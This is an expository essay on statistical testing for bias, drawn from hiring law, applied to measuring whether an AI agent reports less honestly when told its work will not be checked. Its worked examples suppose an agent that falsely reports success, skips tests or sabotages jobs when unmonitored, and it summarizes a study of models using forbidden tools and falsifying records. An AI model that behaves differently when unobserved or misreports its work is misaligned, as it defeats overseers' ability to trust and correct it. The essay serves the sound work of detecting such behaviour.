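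The 2015 formula also compares each group with the majority, whereas the Guidelines compare it with whichever group has the highest rate. Suppose a program approves 50 percent of the majority and 80 percent of a minority. Under the Guidelines, the majority's impact ratio is 0.63, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the 2015 formula gives 1.6, which suggests no problem.

Watkins and colleagues argue that computer scientists had substituted a small part of a legal process for the whole. They also object that calling the ratio "disparate impact" adds to the confusion, because the term already refers to a body of law and to a court's finding. This objection seems right, because someone who computes a high ratio may believe they have checked whether a program is legal. A low ratio is still a good reason to examine the program more closely.

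By February 2022 the mistake had spread to fairness toolkits, software packages for checking models for bias. The researchers surveyed seven and found that six suggested an 80 percent threshold. One of the six described it as a legal requirement enforced by the EEOC. Another, Aequitas, also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to error rates, such as how often a program wrongly flags someone. Error rates are often low, so this has the same flaw as counting false reports. Rates of 1.0 and 1.3 percent, for example, would fail. Only Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but one data scientist who looked for one there took the 80 percent figure from IBM's toolkit instead.

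Raghavan and Kim worry more about developers using the rule. A court examines what a hiring procedure did to real applicants, whereas a developer can keep adjusting a model until it passes. They describe firms that test a model, remove the data that contribute to a significant gap between groups, rebuild the model and repeat. A firm can also raise the measured rate of the group that was doing badly by adding well-qualified applicants from that group to the test data, which doesn't change how the model treats real applicants.

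An agent's developer could do something similar with easy jobs. Suppose the agent reports honestly on 80 percent of checked jobs and 60 percent of unchecked ones, for a ratio of 0.75. If the developer doubles the size of the test by adding jobs so simple that the agent always reports honestly, the rates become 90 and 80 percent. The ratio rises to 0.89, and the agent passes. The ratio of false-report rates stays at 0.5, so it still shows the disparity that the easy jobs hide.

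New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit and publish the tool's impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it sets no minimum ratio. If a tool gives scores rather than decisions, the city's rules base the ratios on the share of each group that scores above the median. This keeps the overall selection rate near 50 percent, which makes ratios for different tools easier to compare.

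But an employer may interview only the top few percent, and the ratio at the median may be a poor estimate of the ratio in that group. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other score above the median, for a ratio of 0.82. Among the top 5 percent of all applicants, the ratio is about 0.60.

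### The case for a simple threshold

Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, credit the rule with "intuitive appeal" and "arithmetic directness", though they also find many ambiguities in its definition. An employer can check its own figures every month, and an outsider can repeat the calculation from four published numbers. Neither has to choose among the accepted significance tests, which occasionally disagree. Because the threshold is public and set before anyone sees the results, an employer can't quietly change it afterwards.

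The ratio also helps prevent a very large pool from making a trivial gap look important. If an employer hires 50 percent of one group and 49.5 percent of another, with a million applicants in each, the difference is highly statistically significant, but the impact ratio is 0.99. This matters for AI developers because some have logs on that scale.

Another advantage of comparing selection rates, according to Raghavan and Kim, is that it doesn't require knowing who would have done the job well, so biased performance records can't distort the result. Comparing rates of false reports lacks this advantage, because a grader has to check each report against the log.

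For a developer, these are good arguments for a simple public threshold fixed in advance, but the threshold doesn't have to be a ratio. A regulator could instead require that the agent make at most 5 more false reports per 1,000 runs when nobody will check than when somebody will. By raw count, the agent made 8 more, so it would fail. This limit is just as easy to audit as a ratio, gives the same answer whether the developer counts honest reports or false ones, and doesn't become far too lenient when failures are rare.

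## Testing whether a difference could be chance, and what small samples miss

The agent made 12 false reports in 1,000 unchecked runs and 4 in 1,000 checked ones. Before acting on that gap, a developer has to determine whether it could be due to chance. Accepted statistical tests give different answers, and with so few false reports, any of them would often miss a real difference.

### Two or three standard deviations

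American courts took their usual test for chance from a jury case, *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). A man convicted in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county had kept Mexican-Americans off its grand juries. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that 79.1 percent of the county's people were Mexican-American, but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years were. Random draws would have included about 688 Mexican-Americans on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. The shortfall was therefore about 29 standard deviations, which chance would produce less than once in 10¹⁴⁰ draws.

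A footnote gave the general rule that, for samples this large, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make the idea of a random draw "suspect to a social scientist." The Court applied the same rule to hiring in *Hazelwood* later that year.

The rule doesn't specify whether the threshold is two or three standard deviations, which matters in close cases. A random draw misses its expected value by at least two standard deviations about 4.6 percent of the time, and by at least three only about 0.3 percent of the time. The choice made no difference when the gap was 29 standard deviations. But in *Boykins v. Maggio* (1983), a federal appeals court counted 17 Black jurors where it expected 27, a gap of two standard deviations by its own rounded figures and about the same size as the agent's.

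Even an enormous gap rules out only chance, not other explanations. Texas suggested that a lack of schooling explained the shortfall. The Court replied that the state tested literacy only after summoning people, and that if the jury commissioners had screened for it earlier, the state should have called them to explain how. The Court also repeated the calculation for adults with some schooling, 65 percent of whom were Mexican-American, and found that chance would still produce such a shortfall less than once in 10⁵⁰ draws.

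### Three tests on 4 against 12

In *Castaneda*, the Supreme Court took the population share from the census, so only the jury lists were subject to luck. The developer has two measured rates, and luck affects both. The two-proportion z-test allows for this. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of runs, and *p* the rate in all the runs together:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

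The denominator is the standard deviation the gap would have if the condition had no effect. For the agent, *p* is 16/2,000, or 0.008, and the denominator is 0.00398. Dividing the gap of 0.008 by this gives a *z* of 2.01 and a p-value of 0.045, so the difference is barely significant. But the p-value comes from a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when events are rare.

Fisher's exact test needs no bell curve. It is the card-shuffling test from the forty-applicant example, this time with 16 marked cards among 2,000 and two piles of 1,000. The probability that the first pile gets exactly *k* marked cards is

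*P*(*k*) = C(1000, *k*) × C(1000, 16 − *k*) / C(2000, 16)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Adding the probabilities for *k* = 0 to 4 gives 0.038. Doubling that, to include equally lopsided deals in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.076, which is not significant.

Much of the disagreement arises because false reports come in whole numbers. With 16 of them, a split of 4 and 12 has a Fisher p-value of 0.076, and the next more lopsided split, 3 and 13, has a p-value of 0.021. A developer who uses a 5 percent threshold is therefore in effect using one of about 2 percent.

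Lancaster's mid-p correction reduces this problem by counting only half the probability of the observed split. A split of exactly 4 and 12 in a given direction has a probability of 0.027. Subtracting half of that from 0.038 leaves 0.024, and doubling gives a p-value of 0.048, so the difference is significant again.

| False reports, unchecked and checked | z-test | Fisher's exact test | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
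| 13 and 3 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 12 and 4 | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| 11 and 5 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

All three tests treat the two sets of runs as separate samples, although the developer gave the agent the same 1,000 jobs twice. McNemar's test, which is designed for matched pairs, uses only the 16 jobs on which the agent was honest in one run and dishonest in the other. If a change in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 and 4 would have a probability of 0.077, almost the same as Fisher's result. Matching makes little difference to the p-value here because nearly every run is honest.

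### The dispute over which test to use

Specialists have argued for decades about which of these tests suits hiring data. Morgan (2010), in *Statistical Significance Standards for Basic Adverse Impact Analysis*, explains that much depends on whether the employer knows in advance how many people it will select. An employer with 16 vacancies will hire 16 people whoever applies. Fisher's test fits this case because it treats both the size of each group and the total number selected as fixed. An employer who passes everyone above a set score doesn't know the total beforehand, so some specialists prefer a test that lets the total vary in that case.

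The agent is more like the exam with a pass mark, because the developer chooses the number of runs but not the total number of false reports. Defenders of Fisher's test reply that this total gives almost no information about which group did better, so little is lost by treating it as fixed. Morgan notes that the statistician Graham Upton endorsed a test that doesn't fix the total in 1982, then switched to Fisher's model in 1992.

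In practice, the bigger objection to Fisher's test is that it misses more real differences. Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test for Adverse Impact*, simulated conditions typical of hiring data and found that mid-p outperformed Fisher's test across a wide range of them, tending to have more power while keeping the rate of false alarms close to 5 percent. Mid-p also controlled false alarms better than the z-test in very small samples, though the z-test sometimes had slightly more power.

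However, "close to 5 percent" is an average. If checking has no effect and the agent makes exactly 16 false reports, they will split 4 to 12 or more unevenly 7.6 percent of the time, and mid-p will flag every such split. For other totals, it flags a difference less than 5 percent of the time.

Government practice was less refined. Morgan reports that the Labor Department office overseeing federal contractors used z-tests with a threshold of two standard deviations in the vast majority of its settlements, and Fisher's test for very small samples. He expected this practice to continue, and noted that the uncorrected Fisher test usually produces the fewest false alarms.

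That caution protects an employer from an unfair accusation, but it is a poor reason to choose a test when a developer is trying to show that a model is safe, because a cautious test is more likely to miss a real difference. Mid-p seems the better choice for the agent, provided the developer commits to it before seeing any results.

The developer also has to decide whether to test for a difference in one direction or both. Testing only whether unchecked runs are worse (a one-sided test) halves each p-value in the table. Fisher's falls from 0.076 to 0.038, which makes the result significant. Morgan favors two-sided tests in employment cases because Title VII protects every group, and says analysts should make this choice beforehand.

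There are already six p-values for the same 16 false reports, ranging from 0.022 to 0.076. According to an article from IPMA-HR, an association of public-sector personnel managers, one set of data can produce at least five different *z* values. For example, a common adjustment for whole-number counts lowers the agent's *z* from 2.01 to 1.76 and raises the p-value to 0.08. A developer who wanted to find no significant difference could choose that version, a critic could choose the original, and both would be using a textbook method. The plan written before the first run should therefore name the test, the direction, the threshold and the number of runs.

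### Changing one outcome

The federal agencies had a simpler way to check whether a result depended on chance. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the example of an employer that hired 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The selection rates are 20 and 15 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the rates would have been 20 percent for Black applicants and 18.75 percent for white applicants. When one different choice would reverse the gap like this, the agencies generally would not take action or ask for validation unless the lower rate persisted over time.

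The agent's result easily passes this check. Moving one false report from the unchecked runs to the checked ones leaves 11 and 5, and the developer would have to move five to reverse the direction of the difference, so the direction is fairly stable. But moving just one raises the z-test's p-value from 0.045 to 0.13, so whether the difference is statistically significant depends on a single run.

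Changing a single label can alter the result, even without a new run. If the grader decides that one of the 12 false reports was a harmless ambiguity, the counts become 11 and 4, and the p-value rises to 0.07. The three people who labeled responses for *PowerBench* disagreed on more than a quarter of them, so one changed label in 2,000 is plausible. A developer should recalculate the result with the doubtful labels counted both ways.

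### How often a test misses a real difference

The EEOC and its partner agencies also explained that they relied on the four-fifths rule rather than on statistical significance because, in a small sample, "even a large real difference between groups" is unlikely to be statistically significant.

In *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, Collins and Morris (2008) compared the false alarm rates and power of several tests. They found that significance testing had limited value in small samples because every test had low power. The ordinary z-test did reasonably well unless the sample was extremely small. They advised against Fisher's test because it was too cautious and missed considerably more real differences.

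Sometimes a test has no power at all. In another of the agencies' examples, an employer chooses four people from 20 men and 10 women. Even if all four were men, Fisher's test would give a p-value of at least 0.18, so no possible result could count as significant evidence that the employer disadvantaged women. Similarly, if the agent made five false reports, all of them in unchecked runs, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.06. With equal numbers of runs in each condition, an agent can't fail the test unless it makes at least six false reports.

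But a test can still be useful when there are few events. A digest of rulings from the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development describes a 1981 case in which 23 of a company's 253 hourly employees were Black, as were 8 of the 14 people it discharged that year. If a company picks 14 of those 253 workers at random, it will pick eight or more Black workers about three times in a million. The state's review commission held that the number of Black workers discharged was too small for any statistically significant conclusion. This was wrong, because 14 discharges are enough to detect a disparity this large, though too few to detect a modest one.

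The developer can calculate the power of the agent's test before running it. Suppose the true rates of false reports are 4 and 12 per 1,000. With 1,000 runs in each condition, the z-test will find a significant difference about 52 percent of the time, and Fisher's test about 43 percent. So the z-test will miss a threefold increase in false reporting in about half of such experiments, and the developer could then truthfully report no significant difference.

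The number of runs needed in each condition for 80 percent power, a common target, is approximately

*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p* is now the average of the two true rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent target.

| True rates per 1,000, checked and unchecked | Runs needed in each condition | False reports expected in total |
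|---|---|---|
| 4 and 12 | 1,950 | 31 |
| 4 and 8 | 5,850 | 70 |
| 0.4 and 1.2 | 19,600 | 31 |

The last column shows that the number of false reports matters more for power than the number of runs. Detecting a threefold difference takes about 31 false reports, whether the agent produces them in 4,000 runs or 40,000. Readers can therefore learn little about the power of a 10,000-run experiment unless the developer also gives the number of false reports. For the first row, Fisher's test would need roughly 2,200 runs in each condition rather than 1,950.

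Employers need large samples too. Scott Morris, who co-wrote both simulation studies, wrote in 2001 about the sample sizes that adverse impact analysis requires. By the formula above, detecting a difference between true pass rates of 50 and 40 percent takes about 390 applicants from each group, while detecting one between 10 and 8 percent takes about 3,200, although the true impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases. Few employers can recruit thousands of extra applicants for a test, but a developer can usually pay for more runs.

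Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Morgan describes a significant result as having "a 95% probability" of not being due to chance, which is the misreading of the p-value mentioned earlier. Suppose a developer tests 100 possible triggers with 1,000 runs per condition, and ten of them raise the rate of false reports from 4 to 12 per 1,000. The z-test will flag about five of those ten and miss the rest. It will also flag four or five of the 90 that have no effect, so nearly half of the flagged triggers will be false alarms.

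### When the sample is very large

With enough data, by contrast, even tiny differences become statistically significant. IPMA-HR warned that applicant pools were growing so large that almost any test would find evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a developer has logs of a million checked and a million unchecked runs, with false-report rates of 12 and 12.5 per 1,000. The *z* is 3.2 and the p-value about 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Yet runs with the promise of a check have only one fewer false report per 2,000, and a tiny difference in the mix of jobs could easily account for that.

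The agencies wanted significance tests mainly when the numbers were large. The EEOC document gives the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, and supposes that national statistics show this rule excluding 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of other white people. The impact ratio is 90/96, or 0.94, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. The agencies would still find adverse impact because the difference is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. They judged practical importance by comparing rejection rates rather than selection rates, and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

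### Combining small samples

If one sample is too small, a developer can add others. Suppose the developer runs the agent's test in four batches of 250 runs per condition, and each batch produces 3 false reports in unchecked runs and 1 in checked runs. Each batch alone has a p-value of 0.32, so a developer who stopped after the first would report no significant difference. Combining all four gives the original 12 false reports against 4.

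Adding up the counts is safe here because every batch has the same design. It can be badly misleading when the groups differ, as in the invented logs of hard and easy jobs, where the totals were equal even though checking had an effect.

The Mantel-Haenszel test avoids this trap by comparing like with like before adding. Of the 1,000 hard runs, 200 were unchecked and 12 contained false reports. If checking had no effect, about 2.4 of those 12 would fall in the unchecked runs, but 4 did. Of the 1,000 easy runs, 800 were unchecked and 4 contained false reports, so the expected number is 3.2, and again the actual number was 4. The test then adds up the differences between actual and expected counts and divides by their combined standard deviation:

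*z* = Σ(*O* − *E*) / √Σ*V*

Here *O* is the actual count for each kind of job, *E* is the expected count, and *V* is the variance, or squared standard deviation, of the card-shuffling count. The actual counts add up to 8 false reports against 5.6 expected, with a standard deviation of 1.6, which gives a *z* of 1.5 and a p-value of 0.13. The method estimates that the odds of a false report are about 2.5 times as high without a check. This estimate is far from conclusive because it is based on only 16 false reports, but it is much closer to the truth than the finding of no difference.

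Someone still has to decide which data to group together. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a prisoner asked the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to focus on the 1977 grand jury. That grand jury had indicted him, and 1977 was the only year in which the same three commissioners had served together. The court refused to consider that year alone, citing the requirement in *Castaneda* that underrepresentation extend over a significant period. A longer period gives more data, but the prisoner had a reasonable point, since earlier commissioners might have behaved differently. Developers have the same problem whenever they update a model, because even 10,000 runs from last spring may not show how the current version behaves.

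Repeating the same jobs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a developer gets 1,000 runs per condition by giving the agent 100 jobs ten times each, and all 12 unchecked false reports come from two of those jobs. The tests above would treat the 12 reports as independent, although they are evidence about only two jobs. The developer should keep all the runs of a job together when calculating the uncertainty, or run more jobs.

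### Intervals that include zero

*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) shows how these problems arise in research on AI models. The study ran seven models under many pairs of conditions to see what made them break the rules of a task. In one set of tasks, a model had a normal tool and a risky tool that its instructions warned it about. The normal tool either worked, failed temporarily or failed for good. Seven models and three scenarios gave 21 combinations to compare.

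When the normal tool failed permanently rather than temporarily, use of the risky tool rose in 18 combinations and fell in none. About half of the 95 percent confidence intervals for the change lay entirely above zero. The rest included zero, but that isn't evidence of no effect. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all 18 would go the same way less than once in 100,000 tries. The combinations aren't fully independent because they share models and scenarios, but the pattern is still strong evidence that permanent failure mattered. The models had no acceptable way to give up, because the software answered any reply without a tool call with a prompt to continue.

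As a check, the researchers also compared only what a model did before it could know whether the normal tool would work immediately or after a wait. The instructions and tools were identical up to that point, so behavior should have been the same. Fifteen of the 21 combinations showed no difference, and every interval included zero.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because each side had only 25 to 27 runs. In 14 of the 15 unchanged combinations, the model never used the risky tool. With no uses in 27 runs on either side, the study's method gives an interval for the difference from about 12 percentage points below zero to 12 above. If one side had no uses, the other would need at least five in 27 runs for the interval to exclude zero. A real increase from 0 to 10 percent would produce that many uses only about 13 percent of the time. The identical text the model saw is therefore better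 evidence that nothing differed than the intervals are.

The comparisons that put the model under pressure, such as a tight deadline or a large financial loss, had at most six runs on each side. When the behavior appears in none of six runs on either side, the interval for the difference extends about 39 percentage points in each direction. Most of these comparisons showed no change, but so few runs could miss a very large effect.

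Qi and colleagues also had an accidental control for how much results vary by chance. In a separate set of tasks, models filled in records such as insurance claims, and the researchers counted false or misleading entries. One comparison was meant to vary the consequences that the model saw for each choice, but in two of the five scenarios the text was the same in both conditions. Across the 14 combinations of model and scenario with identical text, the rate of such entries rose in 7, fell in 5 and stayed level in 2. Across the 21 where the text differed, it rose in 8, fell in 6 and stayed level in 7. Counting rises and falls would suggest an effect in both groups, although chance alone could explain every change where the text was identical.

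One of the 21 intervals in the second case lay above zero. The researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons, and 21 independent tests with a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm about two times in three. A single significant result in a table that size is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

Averaging over scenarios could also have hidden real effects. Adding a sentence stating a preferred outcome raised the rate of distorted records from 37.5 to 45.3 percent in medical claims, but lowered it from 88.7 to 81.5 percent in reports of album sales. Those two changes average close to zero, and they would also largely cancel in a Mantel-Haenszel test, which works best when the effect has the same direction in every group. In another comparison, telling the model that someone would benefit from a good outcome lowered the average rate from 36.7 to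 32.5 percent. A one-sided test, chosen on the assumption that incentives can only make models less honest, could not have detected that decrease.

The same interval method can be applied to the agent, which made 12 false reports in unchecked runs and 4 in checked runs. This gives an interval from just under zero to about 17 extra false reports per 1,000 unchecked runs. Because the interval includes zero, a developer could report that the test found no clear difference between checked and unchecked work. But the same data are consistent with the agent making about 17 more false reports per 1,000 runs when its work is unchecked.

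## Deciding how large a difference matters

The agent made 8 more false reports per 1,000 runs when told that nobody would check its work. A significance test can help a developer decide whether that gap is real, but not whether it has practical significance, meaning that it is large enough to matter. Courts have used the phrase "practical significance" in two senses, and some have mistaken doubts about the evidence for a judgment about size.

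### Confidence and magnitude

*Disparate Statistics* (Tobia, 2017) distinguishes two inquiries. In a confidence inquiry, a court considers how strongly the evidence supports the existence of a disparity. In a magnitude inquiry, it considers whether the disparity is large enough to matter legally.

A case about drug tests in Boston shows how little one depends on the other. Between 1999 and 2006 the city tested its police officers' hair every year for cocaine and other drugs. Ten Black plaintiffs, eight of whom the city had fired, denied using cocaine and argued that the test gave false positives on types of hair common among Black people. The appeals court's opinion, *Jones v. City of Boston* (Kayatta, 2014), sets out results that neither side disputed.

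| | Black officers' tests positive | White officers' tests positive | Gap in percentage points | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 6 of 529 (1.1%) | 3 of 1,260 (0.2%) | 0.9 | 2.01 |
| 1999–2006 | 55 of 4,222 (1.3%) | 30 of 10,835 (0.3%) | 1.0 | 7.14 |

The gap is about the same in both rows. In 2003 alone it was 2.01 standard deviations, exactly as borderline as the agent's. With eight years of data it was 7.14, which all but rules out chance. (The city objected that it had tested many of the same people year after year, so the results weren't independent, but it raised this too late and in too little detail.)

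The size of the gap is harder to agree on, because several correct figures describe it differently. Black officers passed the test 98.7 percent of the time and white officers 99.7 percent, a difference of one percentage point and an impact ratio of 0.99. But Black officers were also nearly five times as likely to test positive. Kayatta complains that the two sides fought over such descriptions in their briefs without helping the court.

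### The case for a minimum size

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so a rule based on significance alone is most likely to flag employers with many applicants. The psychologists Rick Jacobs and Kevin Murphy, with Jay Silva, made this complaint in a 2013 paper subtitled "Being Big Is Worse than Being Bad."

Murphy and Jacobs (2012), in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, propose that courts and agencies first look at a measure of the difference's size that doesn't grow with the sample. If that measure is small, they would not treat the difference as adverse impact, even if it is statistically significant. Murphy and Jacobs expect this to spare employers and courts from claims based on trivial differences and let agencies concentrate on practices that actually discriminate.

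They recommend two measures. One is the standardized difference, *d*, which is the gap between two groups divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. Suppose each of the agent's runs scores 1 for a false report and 0 otherwise. At a false-report rate of 0.008, the standard deviation is √(0.008 × 0.992), or 0.089, so a gap of 0.008 gives a *d* of about 0.09. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect.

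The other measure is the percentage of variance explained, meaning how much of the variation between runs disappears once the condition is known. For two conditions with equal numbers of runs, it is

*V* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² / [4*p*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the overall rate. For the agent, *V* is about 0.2 percent. Cohen's small effect corresponds to about 1 percent, and the Boston gap explains about 0.4 percent. Anyone who used Cohen's small effect as the minimum would dismiss both the agent's gap and Boston's.

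Whether a result is significant depends on both the size of the difference and the number of runs, because *z*² equals *V* times the total number of runs. For the agent, *V* is 0.002 and there were 2,000 runs, so *z*² is about 4 and *z* is about 2. With 200,000 runs and the same two rates, *z* would be about 20, but *V* would still be 0.002.

The U.S. Labor Department has also favored looking at the size of a difference. Its Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which oversaw hiring by federal contractors, published guidance on practical significance in 2019. Ruland reports in *Department of Labor Relies on SIOP Members for Adverse Impact Guidance* that the guidance cited a 2017 chapter on the subject by Oswald, Dunleavy and Shaw. Tobia cites the same chapter for a list of warnings about p-values, including that even a tiny p-value doesn't show that an effect is large or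 important.

The OFCCP defined practical significance as whether a disparity "reflects meaningful harm to the disfavored group". Harm is a better basis than variance, but in practice the office often used ratios instead. Its former guidance, *Resolution Procedures*, states that no single measure suits every case and lists several, including the odds ratio and the shortfall in the number of people selected. For hiring, the office treated a gap as very unlikely to be practically significant if the impact ratio was above 0.9, unlikely between 0.8 and 0.9, and likely between 0.7 and 0.8. Boston's ratio of 0.99 would have been well within the first range.

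Boston looks much worse on the other measures the office listed. The odds of a positive test were almost five times as high for Black officers as for white officers. At the white rate, Black officers would have had about 12 positive tests instead of 55.

### Why the Boston court refused

The trial court had rejected the officers' claim because the disparity, though statistically significant, passed the four-fifths rule. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, reversed that part of the decision. Kayatta concedes that the city had some good arguments: the Uniform Guidelines treat the size of a disparity as relevant, a tiny gap is unlikely to reveal hidden intent, and an employer who tries to remove a tiny gap can't be confident that a replacement practice will do any better.

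But Kayatta found no principled way to draw the line. Statisticians have an accepted threshold for significance but none for importance, so a judge who calls a gap practically significant may only mean that it seems big enough to sue over. How large a gap matters also depends on the kind of harm. Kayatta notes that a small percentage increase in mild side effects from one drug might be tolerable when the same increase in deaths from another would not be. Similarly, labeling police officers as drug users and firing them is worse than marking them down on one part of a promotion test.

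Maatman and Riley (2014), two lawyers commenting on the decision, say that the court dropped the requirement because it couldn't define an acceptable test. That description is fair, but it makes the ruling look weaker than it is. A convention about size would be possible, since the 5 percent threshold for p-values is also only a convention. The comparison with drugs is the stronger point, because it suggests that no single convention could work for every kind of harm.

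The court also thought other parts of the law would filter out trivial claims. A small gap reaches statistical significance only in a large sample, and if the employer justifies the practice, the plaintiff has to find an alternative with less impact, which is harder when there is little impact to reduce. When the Boston case returned to the First Circuit in 2016, the court held that the hair test was job-related but left a jury to decide whether the city should have added follow-up urine tests, according to NT Lakis' *Hair testing ruling by First Circuit illustrates challenge of defending selection practice*.

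Tobia defends the decision and goes further. He reads Title VII as requiring a plaintiff to show a disparate impact, not a large one, so he thinks judges should not consider magnitude at the first stage. (Kayatta had found the wording unhelpful, since a dictionary defines "disparate" as "markedly distinct" but also lists "different" as a synonym.) Tobia would consider magnitude at the second stage, when the employer has to justify the practice. He complains that some courts get this backwards and dismiss a disparity as too small, then accept a weak link between the test and the job.

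The trial court in *Dickerson v. U.S. Steel Corp.* (1978) did examine the link. It rejected a set of employment tests whose scores had a correlation of about 0.3 with job performance, because this explained only 9 percent of success on the job. Tobia approves, but variance explained can easily mislead, and many employers would pay for a test with that correlation. If half the applicants pass the test and half do the job well, a correlation of 0.3 means that 65 percent of those who pass do it well, against 35 percent of those who fail.

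Ko (2016), in *Big Enough To Matter*, also wants courts to rely on statistical significance alone, because the size requirement is too vague to apply consistently. His fallback is to presume that any statistically significant disparity is actionable until someone proves otherwise. Eissenstat sides with employers, arguing that after the Boston ruling they may have to spend a lot of time and money looking for small deviations in their hiring.

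The federal appeals courts are divided over a size requirement. By Ko's count, which Tobia repeats, three circuits oppose one, six support one and three have no clear precedent. Tobia warns that the split may be narrower than it looks, since some of the six may only have doubted the evidence.

### Eleven points in New York

In 1991 the Second Circuit, one of those six, decided a case about a written exam that the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey gave to police officers who wanted to become sergeants. Of 508 white candidates, 455 passed (90 percent), compared with 50 of 64 Black candidates (78 percent). The gap was eleven percentage points, about eleven times the gap in Boston, and amounted to 2.68 standard deviations. Cardamone (1991), in *Waisome v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey*, nevertheless called the disparity "of limited magnitude" and agreed with the trial judge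 that the pass rates didn't differ enough.

Cardamone gave two reasons. The impact ratio was 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule, and the gap would have lost its statistical significance if two more Black candidates had passed. By the usual *z*-test, the gap would then have been 1.98 standard deviations, just under the two that courts look for.

But the number of passes that would change the result measures confidence in the difference, not its size. If ten times as many people had taken the exam and passed at the same rates, two more passes would have barely changed the result, although the exam would have been just as hard on Black candidates. Tobia makes the same criticism of courts that use this kind of argument to judge practical significance. A better description of the size is that seven more Black candidates would have passed at the white rate, 57 instead of 50.

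The candidates won their appeal anyway, because the exam score also counted toward a ranking, and nobody who scored below 76 had a realistic chance of promotion. About 72 percent of white candidates scored at least 76, but only 42 percent of Black candidates did. The Port Authority promoted 14 percent of the white candidates and 8 percent of the Black candidates, a gap of only 1.34 standard deviations. The trial judge had concluded from this that there was no disparate impact. Cardamone disagreed, because only five Black candidates had been promoted, too few for the lack of statistical significance to mean much, and because the gap could be traced to the exam scores.

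A developer can apply this reasoning to rare and serious failures. Suppose the agent falsely reports a successful backup 3 times in unchecked runs and once in checked ones. That difference is far from statistically significant. But if the agent also skips the backup test in 300 unchecked runs and only 100 checked ones, the difference in false reports looks much less like chance.

Judges who compare sizes directly disagree on how to do it. Tobia describes a 1993 decision in which the Fifth Circuit dismissed a gap of 4.5 percentage points because it had once found 7.1 points too small. The court in *Davis v. City of Dallas* objected to comparing raw percentages this way, because it considered 14 percent against 7 a much larger disparity than 97 against 90. That is true of the pass rates, but comparing failure rates instead would reverse the conclusion, as it can under the four-fifths rule.

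### Standard measures on a rare behavior

The measures that Murphy and Jacobs recommend were meant for employment, where outcomes such as failing an exam are often common. They are almost useless for setting a minimum difference when the behavior is rare. Suppose an agent sabotages 1 in 100 jobs when nobody will check and never sabotages a job that is checked. The sabotage clearly depends on the check, yet the check explains only 0.5 percent of the variance.

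If a behavior occurs at rate *r* in unchecked runs and never in checked ones, *V*, the share of variance explained, is *r*/(2 − *r*), or roughly half of *r*. For *V* to reach 1 percent, the behavior has to occur in about 2 percent of unchecked runs. A developer who adopted 1 percent as the minimum could call any rarer behavior negligible without running a test.

The agent's 0.2 percent therefore mainly reflects how rare false reports are. Over a million jobs a day, the agent will make about 8,000 more false reports if customers tell it that nobody will check than if they promise a check.

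Kayatta's remark that tiny gaps rarely reveal hidden intent also applies less well to models. A small gap between two groups of job applicants can have many innocent causes. In the agent's test, only one sentence differs between the two conditions, so if the gap is real and persists when the wording changes, the agent's honesty depends on whether it expects a check. Even a gap of 1 per 1,000 would be worth knowing about, because the same tendency might be much stronger on tasks where the agent has more to gain by lying.

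The developer should therefore investigate any well-established gap, and consider its size only when deciding whether the agent is fit to use. Tobia similarly proposes that courts set no minimum size for recognizing a disparity, but examine its size closely when someone has to justify it.

### Deriving a margin from harm

To decide whether the agent is fit to use, the developer needs a margin, the largest difference it will accept as negligible. The Labor Department's definition suggests basing this margin on harm, as does a rule the EEOC once proposed for age discrimination cases. According to Local Job Network, the rule would weigh the degree of injury, the number of people affected, and what the employer did to prevent or correct the harm. For a model, the corresponding factors are how much harm a failure does, how much the model is used, and how likely someone is to catch the failure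 in time.

Suppose a company saves $5 in reviewers' time on each job that it doesn't check, and is willing to lose $1 of that to extra false reports. A false report costs $100 if somebody catches it before it does damage and $1,100 if nobody does. Let *b* be the acceptable loss per job, *c* the chance of catching a false report, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ the costs of a caught and an uncaught one. Then

margin = *b* / [*c* *h*₁ + (1 − *c*) *h*₂]

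| Chance of catching a false report | Average cost of a false report | Margin per 1,000 jobs | Cost per job of the agent's 8 extra per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $200 | 5 | $1.60 |
| 50% | $600 | 1.7 | $4.80 |
| 0% | $1,100 | 0.9 | $8.80 |

A true difference of 8 per 1,000 would exceed the margin in every row. In the last row, the agent's extra false reports would cost more than the company saves by not checking.

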